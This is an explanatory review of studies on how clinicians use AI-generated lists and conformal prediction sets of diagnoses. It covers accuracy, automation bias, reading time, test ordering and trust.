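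Later work has mostly used other designs. For example, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested a system that restricts people to a set of actions in a simple wildfire-fighting game. Hullman and colleagues' 2025 theoretical paper still described the value of conformal sets for human decisions as "elusive".

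## What happens when physicians are shown lists of diagnoses?

The people in the experiments above had no special expertise. Physicians might use a list better, because they can check each diagnosis against what they know, or they might ignore it. Most of the evidence about physicians comes from studies of language models that list a fixed number of diagnoses, with no coverage guarantee. Physicians given such lists have generally done better than physicians given no AI help. But in a trial comparing a list with other forms of AI advice, the list helped least, for reasons that may have little to do with its length.

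### A trial with 101 radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Every radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing in an answer rather than choosing from options. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

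One group of 24 radiologists worked without AI. The others saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Of these, 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, and 23 saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | Average length in words | Cases where the top suggestion was right | Change in accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Answers that matched a wrong top suggestion |
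|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 | 15 of 20 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 209 | 13 of 20 | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 16 of 20 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The last column gives a range for two groups because their results depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. In both groups, radiologists repeated the wrong diagnosis more often when the explanation was wrong too.

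Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. The result for the list is compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to a 9-point gain, so lists may still help. The group with reasoning did better than the group with the list by 9.7 points (95% interval 3.2 to 16.3). The order was the same when radiologists worked on cases from their own subspecialty, with gains of 3.7 points for the list, 7.9 for a single diagnosis and 13.0 for reasoning. Only the gain with reasoning was statistically significant.

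The results for wrong advice are more worrying, because they suggest that lists may not reduce automation bias. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, most radiologists gave it anyway. Those shown a single wrong diagnosis gave it less than a third of the time, although they saw no alternatives.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so doctors stop considering others. They cite research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. They interpret this research as showing that the more causes a diagram includes, the less likely people are to think of others. They argue that step-by-step reasoning gives doctors something to check and leaves them free to think of alternatives when the reasoning looks wrong.

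### Does the list's apparent completeness explain the result?

The trial compared different advice as well as different formats, because GPT-4's answers changed depending on the type of output requested. For example, one 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and many masses in her liver. The diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 named this as the diagnosis in its step-by-step reasoning and as a possible source of the cancer in its single-diagnosis output. Its list omitted melanoma and gave metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis. Radiologists who saw the list for this patient therefore got advice that would have been worse in any format.

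GPT-4's list put the right diagnosis first in 13 of the 20 cases, and its reasoning reached the right conclusion in 16. A rough calculation suggests that this three-case difference could account for most of the 9.7-point gap in accuracy between the two groups. When the first diagnosis on the list was right, radiologists gave that diagnosis up to 88% of the time. When it was wrong, at most 20% to 37% of their answers could have been right, because the rest repeated the error. Correcting the first diagnosis would therefore raise accuracy on a case by about 50 to 70 points, and correcting it in three of the 20 cases would raise overall accuracy by about 8 to 10 points. This calculation treats the cases as interchangeable, which they aren't.

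Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the odds of a right answer were still about 2.8 times as high with reasoning as with the list. However, unless they say otherwise, they count a list as correct if any of its five diagnoses is right. By that standard, the list and the reasoning were each right in 16 cases. If the adjustment used the same standard, it did not account for the three cases in which the list included the right diagnosis but put a wrong one first.

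They also compared the groups on cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists' accuracy on these cases was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. The group sizes imply that only 8 of the 20 cases qualified. The list helped about as much as reasoning did, but accuracy was so high that GPT-4 must have been right in all or nearly all of these cases, so the comparison can't show how radiologists respond to a wrong list.

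The list's apparent completeness can also explain only some of the errors. The right diagnosis was first on the list in 13 of the 20 cases, second in 3 and missing in the other 4. In the 3 cases where it was second, radiologists who gave the first diagnosis had the right one on the screen, so believing the list was complete can't explain their mistake. They more likely trusted GPT-4's ranking, and the wording of the list probably encouraged them to. In the melanoma case, the first diagnosis was labeled the "best fit", and each of the others came with reasons why it was less likely.

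The paper's discussion describes the list as giving no explicit reasoning for each option, but its results section and example show a short justification for every diagnosis. The trial therefore compared a long argument for one diagnosis with a ranked list whose text argued for the first entry.

These problems limit what we can learn from the trial about prediction sets. Asking GPT-4 for a list seems to have made its top diagnosis worse, but asking a classifier for a prediction set doesn't make its top label worse, because both come from the same scores. A designer can also show a set without ranking it, as Cresswell and colleagues did with members of the public. Doctors may follow a wrong first suggestion even when the right diagnosis is just below it, and this is the result most likely to apply to prediction sets.

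### When the right label is missing

A better test of apparent completeness is to remove the right answer from some lists and leave everything else unchanged. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) did this in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, although the task was annotation rather than diagnosis. Eighteen people marked medical terms in hospital notes and matched each to a concept in a catalogue of more than 400,000. For example, "carbo" in one note meant the cancer drug carboplatin. The researchers call the participants clinicians, but 4 were medical graduates and 14 were medical students.

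Five people had to search the catalogue for every label. Six others saw ten suggested labels for each term they marked, and these included a correct one 83% of the time. Another seven saw the same suggestions, except that the team had removed the correct label for some terms, which lowered the figure to 73%. Both groups that saw suggestions could also search for other labels.

The team removed the right label for some terms from the lists. People who saw the altered lists found and labelled those terms correctly 53% of the time, compared with 76% in both other groups, including the one that saw no list.

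Yet the participants had learned fairly well when to rely on the suggestions. When the software's suggestions included no right label, people with lists searched further 82% to 85% of the time, and they labelled these difficult terms correctly almost as often as people without lists (48% to 49%, compared with 52%). When the list included a right label, they searched only 17% of the time.

Participants did worse when the team removed a label that the software would normally have found, searching 73% of the time. Levy and colleagues conclude that people considered whether the software should recognize a term as well as whether the right label seemed to be missing. Some of those who didn't search settled for a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo" (echocardiogram). Others recorded that the catalogue had no matching concept.

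The failure of some people to search can account for nearly all of the harm. If the 73% who searched had succeeded as often as people without lists (76%), and everyone else had failed, the success rate would have been 0.73 × 76%, or about 55%, which is close to the actual rate of 53%.

With a prediction set, the corresponding danger would be that it omits the correct diagnosis in a case that looks easy. A doctor who sees a single common diagnosis for a routine patient lacks the obvious reason to keep thinking that eight candidate diagnoses for a puzzling patient would provide.

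The lists also saved time. People with suggestions took a median of 3 seconds to label a term, and people without them took 6. On the difficult terms, where the suggestions didn't help, people took about 10 seconds with or without a list.

In a second stage of the study, the software filled in some annotations beforehand, and participants could accept, change or delete them. People still corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly more reluctant to reject text that the software shouldn't have marked. They also added fewer annotations of their own, though they believed they had been thorough. Choosing from a list may keep people more alert than approving a finished answer, but this is tentative because the two stages differed in other ways.

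### Studies in which lists went with better results

McDuff and colleagues tested lists under more favourable conditions, partly because they also judged physicians on lists. Twenty US internists worked on the 302 difficult published cases mentioned earlier. Two internists read each case, and each first wrote up to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using internet search and standard medical references. The other could use the same resources and AMIE, the Google model.

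Physicians' revised lists contained the right diagnosis in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with search alone. AMIE led physicians to add a right diagnosis they had first left out in 73 cases, compared with 37 for search. Revising the list took just over seven minutes with either tool.

However, physicians put the right diagnosis first in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search, which is practically no difference. AMIE helped them think of the right diagnosis but not rank it first. Part of the gain may come from longer lists, which are more likely to include the right diagnosis. The lists averaged 7.6 diagnoses with AMIE and 6.9 with search.

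The study tested a conversation that usually began with a list of diagnoses, rather than a list alone. Physicians used AMIE through a chat window, where the suggested opening question was what the ten most likely diagnoses were and why. They asked an average of about three questions per case.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a list that changed during the consultation, in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, software listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, physicians had no AI and no reference materials. After each consultation, physicians could submit up to three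 diagnoses.

Physicians submitted at least one correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the software and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between physicians and cases. Their first diagnosis was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the software and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Consultations were 10.7% longer with the software, about 35 seconds on average.

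The comparison probably overstates how much the software helps. Family doctors can normally look things up, but these could not. The team deliberately chose difficult cases, and one of the three authors works for the company that makes the software. The benefit seemed to come almost entirely from the harder half of the cases. Accuracy with the software was 44 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points lower in the easiest quarter.

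This resembles the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose sets helped members of the public with hard photographs and hurt them with easy ones. But the way the physician study measured difficulty exaggerates the contrast. A case counted as hard if physicians without the software had often got it wrong. Some of those physicians were just unlucky, so any other group would look better on the same cases. Similarly, some were lucky on the easy cases, so any other group would look worse on those.

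The study also helps with interpreting the radiology trial, because its software produced suggestions during every consultation, including those in which physicians couldn't see them. When the suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if it was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. Doctors and software often make the same mistakes independently, so a match doesn't prove that the doctor followed the advice. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 37), which leaves open whether the display caused any over-reliance.

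Some of the radiologists who repeated a wrong first diagnosis would presumably have made the same mistake without GPT-4. The list, the single diagnosis and the reasoning were also wrong in different numbers of cases (7, 5 and 4), and some of GPT-4's errors may have been more convincing than others. Spitzer and colleagues have published their data, so readers should be able to check how often the group without AI made the same mistakes.

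### Thinking of a diagnosis and choosing it

In the studies of AMIE and the Madrid software, lists had a clearer effect on whether physicians included the right diagnosis than on whether they put it first. Spitzer and colleagues asked for one answer, and their list had little measurable effect. This may be because a list reminds doctors of diagnoses they hadn't considered but doesn't help them much with choosing between them. Such reminders would still be useful early in an investigation, when the doctor is deciding which tests to order, but less useful to a radiologist who has to commit to a diagnosis.

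Two other studies do report better final diagnoses, but both gave physicians more than a list. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that produced its own possible diagnoses and next steps, then wrote a summary comparing them with the physician's and giving points for and against each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians, nearly all internists, worked on written cases. Of these, 27 were randomly assigned to see GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first using conventional resources, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

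Graders scored the answers for reasoning, final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 85% on average. The others scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. Seeing the analysis raised the second group's scores on final diagnosis and next steps alone in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. According to Everett and colleagues, an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from access to ordinary GPT-4. They credit the improvement to the structured comparison, although the two trials recruited different physicians.

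One result suggests that physicians who see a list still consider other diagnoses. The team examined 29 cases in which physicians had seen GPT-4's analysis first. In 28 of them, at least one of the physician's three diagnoses did not appear in GPT-4's output. These physicians had to name three diagnoses, which may have encouraged them to look further than a radiologist who needs only one.

When physicians answered first, all three of their diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's output in 48% of a matching sample. GPT-4 had already received the physician's answer, and its supposedly independent analysis seems to have drifted towards it. A language model that is given the doctor's opinion first may therefore produce a list that matches it too closely. An ordinary image classifier doesn't have this problem because its only input is the image.

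*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Five junior specialists in China diagnosed 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders, naming one main diagnosis and three alternatives for each. They then reviewed the output of PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, and diagnosed the cases again. Junior specialists without help gave the right main diagnosis 35% of the time on average. After seeing PULSE's output, the five were right between 48% and 56% of the time. They corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors and abandoned some correct diagnoses, but all five gained more correct diagnoses than they lost.

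That study had no comparison group that took a second look without PULSE, so some of the improvement could come from the extra time. The specialists' final answers also agreed closely with PULSE's, and its main diagnosis was right 57% of the time. They may have improved mainly by adopting the answers of a more accurate system, which they could also have done if they had seen only one diagnosis.

These four studies support the claim that physicians do better with a capable model than without one. They don't show whether several diagnoses are better than one, because none had a group that saw only the AI's top diagnosis. Only the radiology trial made that comparison. Its estimate was 2.5 points lower for the list than for the single diagnosis, a difference too small to mean much with groups of 24 and 30.

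### Agreement in 102,059 virtual visits

Data from ordinary care are harder to interpret. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (2023) covers 102,059 online visits over four months in the United States on the K Health platform. Patients answered a chatbot's questions. A clinician then read a summary of the answers and the AI's list of possible diagnoses, communicated with the patient and recorded a final diagnosis.

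An editorial about the study, *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support* (Kueper, 2023), breaks down the clinicians' choices. They recorded the AI's top diagnosis in 60.9% of visits, one from lower on its list in 23.3% and one that was not on the list in 15.8%. The final diagnosis was therefore on the list in 84.2% of visits. More than a quarter of these diagnoses came from below the top position, so clinicians evidently did more than accept the first suggestion.

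The 84.2% figure comes from comparing the lists with what clinicians recorded, which may not be the true diagnosis, so it does not measure the lists' coverage. For this reason, Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) class it as agreement in their review of AI support for remote consultations, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*. The clinicians had also seen the list before they decided, so it could have influenced the diagnoses it was judged against.

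Suppose the list contains the true diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients, and clinicians choose correctly for all 80. For 10 of the other 20, they accept a wrong diagnosis from the list. Agreement is then 90%, although coverage is only 80%. Agreement rises as clinicians trust the list more, and it would reach 100% if they always chose from the list, however few true diagnoses it contained. Agreement can also be lower than coverage, because it falls when the list contains the true diagnosis but the clinician records a diagnosis that isn't on it.

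Doctors who hadn't seen the AI's list would be fairer judges, and the study used a panel of them for some cases. But Kueper notes that the panel reached a consensus in only 58.2% of those cases. Many primary care patients have vague or early symptoms, and there may be no test result to settle the diagnosis. Kueper suggests measuring outcomes that matter to patients, such as whether the treatment worked, as well as agreement.

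The sample also favoured clear-cut cases. The study left out patients whose final diagnosis was nonspecific (8.4% of those otherwise eligible) and patients with more than one diagnosis (4.9%). A list might be most useful, or most confusing, for these patients. Eight common diagnoses made up 69% of the remaining visits. Another 372,910 people finished the chatbot interview, saw its list and chose not to consult a clinician, so nobody knows how accurate their lists were.

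*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined virtual urgent care visits. Ba Srada and colleagues report that the AI's initial recommendations matched the physician's final ones in only 56.8% of 461 visits. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's as better in 11.3%, so the low rate of agreement didn't mean that the AI was usually wrong. But the study excluded cases in which the AI had low confidence, and the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. Physicians could see the AI's recommendations but may not have looked at them, so the study can't show whether the advice changed what they did.

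### Trials of conformal sets with clinicians

Most of the lists described so far lacked a coverage guarantee, and their length did not vary with the model's uncertainty. GPT-4 gave the radiologists five diagnoses whether the case was easy or hard, so they could not have learned to treat a short list as a sign of confidence.

Searches of arXiv and PubMed Central found no trial in which practising clinicians made decisions with conformal prediction sets. Neither covers trial registries, so a trial could be under way or unpublished. The closest studies did not test clinical decisions. Lu and colleagues only interviewed clinicians. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares conformal sets for cervical cell images with the sets of labels that several experts assigned to the same images. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often included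 classes that the experts thought unlikely. This suggests clinicians might find some of the candidates distracting, but nobody used the sets in the study.

*Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists as future work randomised trials comparing radiologists' accuracy and decision time with and without the system. It recommends including both novices and experts.

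A trial that compared a conformal system only with no system would not show whether the sets themselves helped. If radiologists did better, it could be because the sets varied in length, or simply because the radiologists saw a good classifier's top label. To distinguish these explanations, a trial would need to give some clinicians the top label, some a list of fixed length and some a conformal set, all from the same classifier. It would also need enough cases in which the set omits the right diagnosis. With 90% coverage and 20 cases per radiologist, as in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, each radiologist would see only about two such cases.

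## When does a set cost more attention than it saves?

A prediction set that contains the right diagnosis may still not be worth showing. The clinician has to read and compare the candidates, may order tests to exclude some of them, and may lose trust in the system if it often lists implausible ones. Since no published trial seems to have tested conformal sets with practising clinicians, most of the evidence on these burdens comes from older software called diagnosis generators.

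Diagnosis generators, such as DXplain and Isabel, are programs that list possible diagnoses based on the symptoms and test results a clinician enters. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 36 articles on 11 of these programs. The lists have no coverage guarantee, and their length is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty. They are relevant here because they give the reader the same kind of work as a long prediction set.

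### Reading and comparing candidates

Early programs produced long lists. In the studies that Riches and colleagues reviewed, Meditel averaged more than 40 diagnoses per case and QMR (Quick Medical Reference) averaged 48.5. Isabel, a newer program, averaged 13 in one study and 30 in another. Clinicians who read only the top of a list save time but will sometimes miss the right diagnosis. Across four results, the right diagnosis was among the first ten in 44% to 78% of cases.

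A case took 22 minutes with Meditel, 30 minutes with DXplain and up to four hours with QMR. Users probably spent much of this time entering findings in each program's own vocabulary, which an image classifier doesn't require, so these figures overstate the time spent reading the suggested diagnoses.

Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, measured how much time diagnostic suggestions added to a case. Seventy-six British paediatricians and medical students worked on simulated cases of sick children. They wrote down their diagnoses, tests and treatments, then saw ten unranked suggestions from Isabel, the reminder system, and could revise their plans. Reading the suggestions and revising took a median of one minute, on top of about six minutes for the case. Consultants took 42 seconds and students 3 minutes 42 seconds.

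After participants saw the suggestions, their own lists grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7. An expert panel judged 0.7 diagnoses per list irrelevant before the suggestions and 1.4 afterwards, so irrelevant diagnoses accounted for about 40% of the growth.

Reading time also depends on how much text accompanies each diagnosis. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses were more than three times as long as its single-diagnosis answers, because each entry came with a justification. The names alone would have taken a few seconds to read.

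*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a much simpler display. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes marking suspected nodules. On the X-rays where the box was right, they took 4.9 seconds longer with it, a large increase over their median times without boxes, which ranged from 4 to 10 seconds. They first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but then looked at it for longer and searched more of the lungs. Their accuracy on these X-rays rose from 64–82% to 83–99%, so the extra time was probably worthwhile.

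The radiologists always read the X-rays with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so practice could explain some of the difference in reading time. Boxes also differ from prediction sets because a box marks a location, while a set lists possible diagnoses that the reader has to weigh against each other.

None of these studies varied the number of candidates while keeping the cases the same, so we don't know how much attention each additional candidate takes. We can't estimate this from the experiments with members of the public, because doctors' knowledge may let them dismiss an implausible diagnosis very quickly.

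### Ordering tests to exclude candidates

Doctors seem to dismiss most additional diagnoses without testing for them. Testing for every diagnosis on a longer list would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. In the experiment with simulated children, participants added 1.8 diagnoses per case but only 0.09 irrelevant or harmful tests. They added at least one important test in 9% of case attempts and removed one in 6%.

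*Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006) found a similar pattern with real patients. Junior doctors in four British paediatric units consulted Isabel when they were unsure of a diagnosis. The average number of diagnoses they considered rose from 2.2 to 3.2, and the average number of tests from 2.7 to 2.9, or about one extra test for every five extra diagnoses. An expert panel judged none of the added tests harmful. However, the doctors recorded their revised plans immediately, so the study would have missed any tests they ordered later because of Isabel's list. Two of the researchers later held shares in the company that sells Isabel.

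Effects on tests and costs varied in other studies. Riches and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 1,902 patients in which a program called Problem-Knowledge Couplers increased laboratory testing and total resource use. But an observational study of DXplain found lower hospital costs, and a study of Meditel found fewer unnecessary tests.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in four Swiss emergency departments, which Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) report in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*. The trial included 1,204 patients with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. The departments alternated between periods with and without the diagnostic program Isabel. During the Isabel periods, nurses urged doctors to consult the program straight after examining the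 patient.

Isabel had no clear effect on testing. Doctors ordered CT scans for 40% of patients with Isabel and 38% without it, and ultrasound for 46% with it and 48% without it. Costs and length of stay were also similar. These results are considerably uncertain, since the interval for CT scans runs from a 25% fall in the odds of a scan to a 26% rise.

Diagnoses did not clearly improve either. The main outcome, a warning sign of a poor diagnosis within 14 days (such as a changed diagnosis, unscheduled care or death), occurred in 18% of patients in both groups. Unscheduled care within seven days was more common with Isabel, at 10% compared with 7% (p = 0.03). But by 14 days the rates were 12% and 11%, and the trial compared more than a dozen other outcomes, so the seven-day result could easily be chance.

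It isn't clear that doctors in the Swiss trial considered more diagnoses with Isabel, so the trial may not show what happens when they do. When patients left the emergency department, doctors had recorded no alternative to the main diagnosis in 79% of cases with Isabel and 78% without it. They may have considered more possibilities earlier and ruled them out, or they may have glanced at the list and carried on as usual.

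### Losing trust

In a 1994 comparison of the diagnostic programs DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, experts judged only 21% to 46% of the suggested diagnoses appropriate, depending on the program. If 25% of a list of 40 were appropriate, a clinician would have 30 diagnoses to dismiss. The lists also included only 27% to 39% of the diagnoses the experts thought should be there.

Doctors might understandably stop consulting such a program, and voluntary use has often been low. Only 6 of the 76 participants in the experiment with simulated children had used Isabel regularly beforehand, although the others had registered for it. But low use may have other causes. In the paediatric units, doctors tried to open Isabel 595 times and succeeded only 226 times, partly because of missing passwords and slow connections.

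Doctors in those units rated Isabel's usefulness for managing patients at 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 5. In 5 of the 104 cases that the panel reviewed, the doctors left out a diagnosis that the panel considered essential, even though Isabel had suggested it. They may have distrusted Isabel, overlooked the diagnosis, or had good reason to reject it. Riches and colleagues report that satisfaction with diagnosis generators was generally high elsewhere, but they warn of reporting bias.

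We don't know whether implausible suggestions make doctors ignore later correct ones. The Swiss trial can't show this because nurses reminded doctors to use the program whether or not the doctors trusted it.

### When a set contains labels that no expert chose

Conformal sets can also contain many implausible labels. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares sets with the labels that four experts gave to the same images. The images were tiles (small sections) of cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya. The possible labels were normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and artefact (a flaw in the sample or image).

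The team trained three standard image classifiers, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and used 1,441 tiles for calibration. It then built sets for 438 test tiles with the basic threshold method, APS and RAPS. Each expert had given every test tile one label. The experts often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

To measure coverage, the team checked whether each set contained the label that most experts chose. It also compared the whole set with all the labels the experts gave. Suppose two experts call a tile normal, two call it low-grade, and the set is {normal, low-grade, artefact}. The set includes both of the experts' labels, but it isn't an exact match because no expert chose artefact.

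The ranges below cover the three classifiers. The team also tested a target of 85%.

| Coverage target | Method | Coverage | Average set size | Share of set's labels that an expert gave | Share of experts' labels in the set | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Basic | 89–93% | 1.60–1.85 | 77–82% | 68–72% | 32–34% |
| 95% | APS | 94–96% | 2.08–2.27 | 68–73% | 75–77% | 26–29% |
| 95% | RAPS | 97–98% | 2.21–2.47 | 63–69% | 78–79% | 18–27% |
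| 90% | Basic | 81–86% | 1.25–1.46 | 83–86% | 60–64% | 35–36% |
| 90% | APS | 91–94% | 1.71–1.93 | 75–80% | 71–74% | 31–35% |
| 90% | RAPS | 92–94% | 1.71–2.02 | 73–80% | 71–74% | 28–34% |
| 80% | Basic | 68–71% | 0.92–0.95 | 83–86% | 48–51% | 34–37% |
| 80% | APS | 86–89% | 1.44–1.55 | 81–84% | 64–66% | 32–34% |
| 80% | RAPS | 89–93% | 1.54–1.82 | 74–82% | 68–74% | 34–35% |

RAPS with a 95% target had the best coverage, but about a third of the labels in its average set were ones no expert had chosen. The sets also left out about a fifth of the labels that experts did choose. A pathologist would have to dismiss the extra labels and remember that others might be missing.

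The extra labels come from the calibrated threshold. With the minimum probability of 0.15 from the earlier worked example, a tile with probabilities of 0.55 for normal, 0.20 for low-grade, 0.17 for artefact and 0.08 for high-grade would get a set of three labels. The set would include artefact even if every expert could see that the image was fine, and including it would not reduce coverage.

Exact matching is a harsh test because conformal prediction is designed to include one true label, not to reproduce disagreement among experts. Each expert could also give only one label, so a label nobody chose might have been someone's second choice. The share of unsupported labels is more relevant to burden, although some of these labels may also be reasonable candidates.

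The basic method fell short of all its targets. One possible reason is that high-grade abnormalities made up 9% of the test tiles but only 4% of the calibration tiles, so the two groups may not have been exchangeable.

A set's size sometimes reflected the experts' disagreement better than its labels did. With APS, ResNet-18 and a 95% target, the set reportedly had as many labels as the experts had used between them for 93% of tiles, but only 29% of those sets matched the experts' labels exactly. If both figures are right, nearly two thirds of the sets had the right number of labels but at least one wrong label.

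### Why average size misleads

Researchers often summarise the burden of prediction sets by their average size, which hides how the sizes vary. For example, a system that gives half its patients two candidate diagnoses and the other half three has the same average, 2.5, as one that gives half its patients one candidate and the other half four.

A clinician who compares every pair in a set of k candidates makes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Sets of two and three need one and three comparisons, an average of 2 per patient. Sets of one and four need none and six, an average of 3. In general, the average number of comparisons is

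(m² − m + v) / 2,

where m is the average set size and v is its variance. With the same average size, the system with more variable sets requires more comparisons.

This doesn't make the more variable system worse. Its singletons need no comparison, so if they are reliable, the clinician can concentrate on the other half of the patients. Clinicians may also check candidates one at a time instead of in pairs, and then the two systems take equally long.

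The more variable system scores higher on another measure, information gain, which is how far a set narrows the possibilities. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) uses this measure in a study of Parkinson's disease and similar disorders. With three possible labels, a set of size k has an information gain of log₂(3/k), which is 1.58 for a set of one and 0 for a set of all three. If the two systems in the illustration choose among four diagnoses, the formula becomes log₂(4/k), and the average gain is 0.71 for the system with sets of two and three and 1.00 for the system with sets of one and four.

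The Parkinson's study also measures the share of sets that contain every label, which is easier to interpret. These sets exclude nothing, so a clinician learns from them only that the system is unsure. They can be common. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, sets for diabetic eye disease averaged 4.35 of five labels, so at least 35% of them must have contained all five. Sets for skin lesions averaged 6.17 of eight. The system uses its sets mainly to choose an action, and a clinician who saw only the recommended action would not have to read them.

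### When a long set is worth reading

Long sets are most useful to a clinician who has no likely diagnosis in mind. In the Madrid simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, accuracy rose by 35 percentage points among the physicians who had done worst without the software, while the best showed no clear gain. Ranking physicians by their unassisted results exaggerates this contrast, as it does for the easy and hard cases in that study. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also reports that lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians and not specialists.

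In the experiment with simulated children, students were the most likely to gain the right diagnosis from Isabel's suggestions, but they also spent the most time on them and added the most irrelevant diagnoses (1.1 per case, compared with 0.3 for consultants). Riches and colleagues found that the programs were less likely to list the right diagnosis for complex cases, where doctors most need suggestions. A conformal set can compensate by including more diagnoses, but doctors then have more to read.

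A long set can also be worthwhile when missing one of its conditions would be dangerous. Isabel's suggestions led participants to add at least one important diagnosis in about one case attempt in eight. Each attempt took roughly a minute of reading, so participants read for about eight minutes and saw five or six irrelevant diagnoses per improved case. In the paediatric units, the share of patients whose doctor had overlooked an essential diagnosis fell from 45% to 33%, or about one improvement for every eight consultations. Eight minutes is a short time to spend catching meningitis but a long time to spend on a harmless rash that would clear up by itself.

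Showing a dangerous diagnosis doesn't ensure that the reader will act on it. In one simulated case, Isabel suggested meningitis or encephalitis to a participant who had not considered either, and the participant made no changes after seeing the suggestion.

The number of tests needed to tell the candidates apart is a better guide to how much work a set adds than the number of candidates. One biopsy can separate the three skin conditions described earlier, so listing all three adds little work. A set of only two diagnoses can add more if each needs its own scan.

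### What a trial should record

A trial of prediction sets should report the distribution of set sizes, including the share of sets that contain only one diagnosis and the share that exclude none. It should also measure the time from when the set appears to when the clinician decides, separately for each set size and for sets with and without the right diagnosis. Timing only the whole consultation would combine time spent reading the set with time spent talking to the patient.

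Eye tracking could show how long clinicians look at each candidate diagnosis, which would help distinguish those they rejected from those they never noticed. But the method loses some data. Matsumoto and colleagues got usable recordings from one radiologist for only 74 of the 96 X-rays in their main analysis.

The trial should record which tests doctors order and cancel, and a panel that doesn't know which patients' doctors saw sets should judge whether each test was necessary. Hautz and colleagues counted tests, costs, length of stay and return visits, but these counts can't show which tests a list of diagnoses prompted. Asking doctors which diagnosis each test is meant to confirm or exclude would link tests to the list. The trial should also count the irrelevant diagnoses that doctors add from the set to their own lists, since these may lead to tests later.

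Measuring trust takes weeks of observation, because a doctor has to see many sets before giving up on them. Researchers could randomly assign some doctors to sets with few implausible candidates and others to sets with many, while keeping coverage the same. They could compare how often each group ignores a correct suggestion and how often it opens the sets when doing so is optional. They would need to count failed logins separately. Doctors' ratings are a weak substitute for these measures. In the paediatric units, the correlation between how useful doctors found Isabel and how much their diagnostic plans improved was only 0.28.

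## When does the coverage guarantee fail in a hospital?

A long set is worth a clinician's attention only if it contains the right diagnosis about as often as promised. A hospital that installs a system with a 90% target may get much lower coverage. The designer may have calibrated the system on too few patients, or the hospital's patients and scanners may differ from those used for calibration.

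### One hospital, one calibration set

The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for the one set a hospital uses. If that set happens to contain unusually easy cases, the threshold for including a diagnosis will be too strict for every later patient until someone recalibrates.

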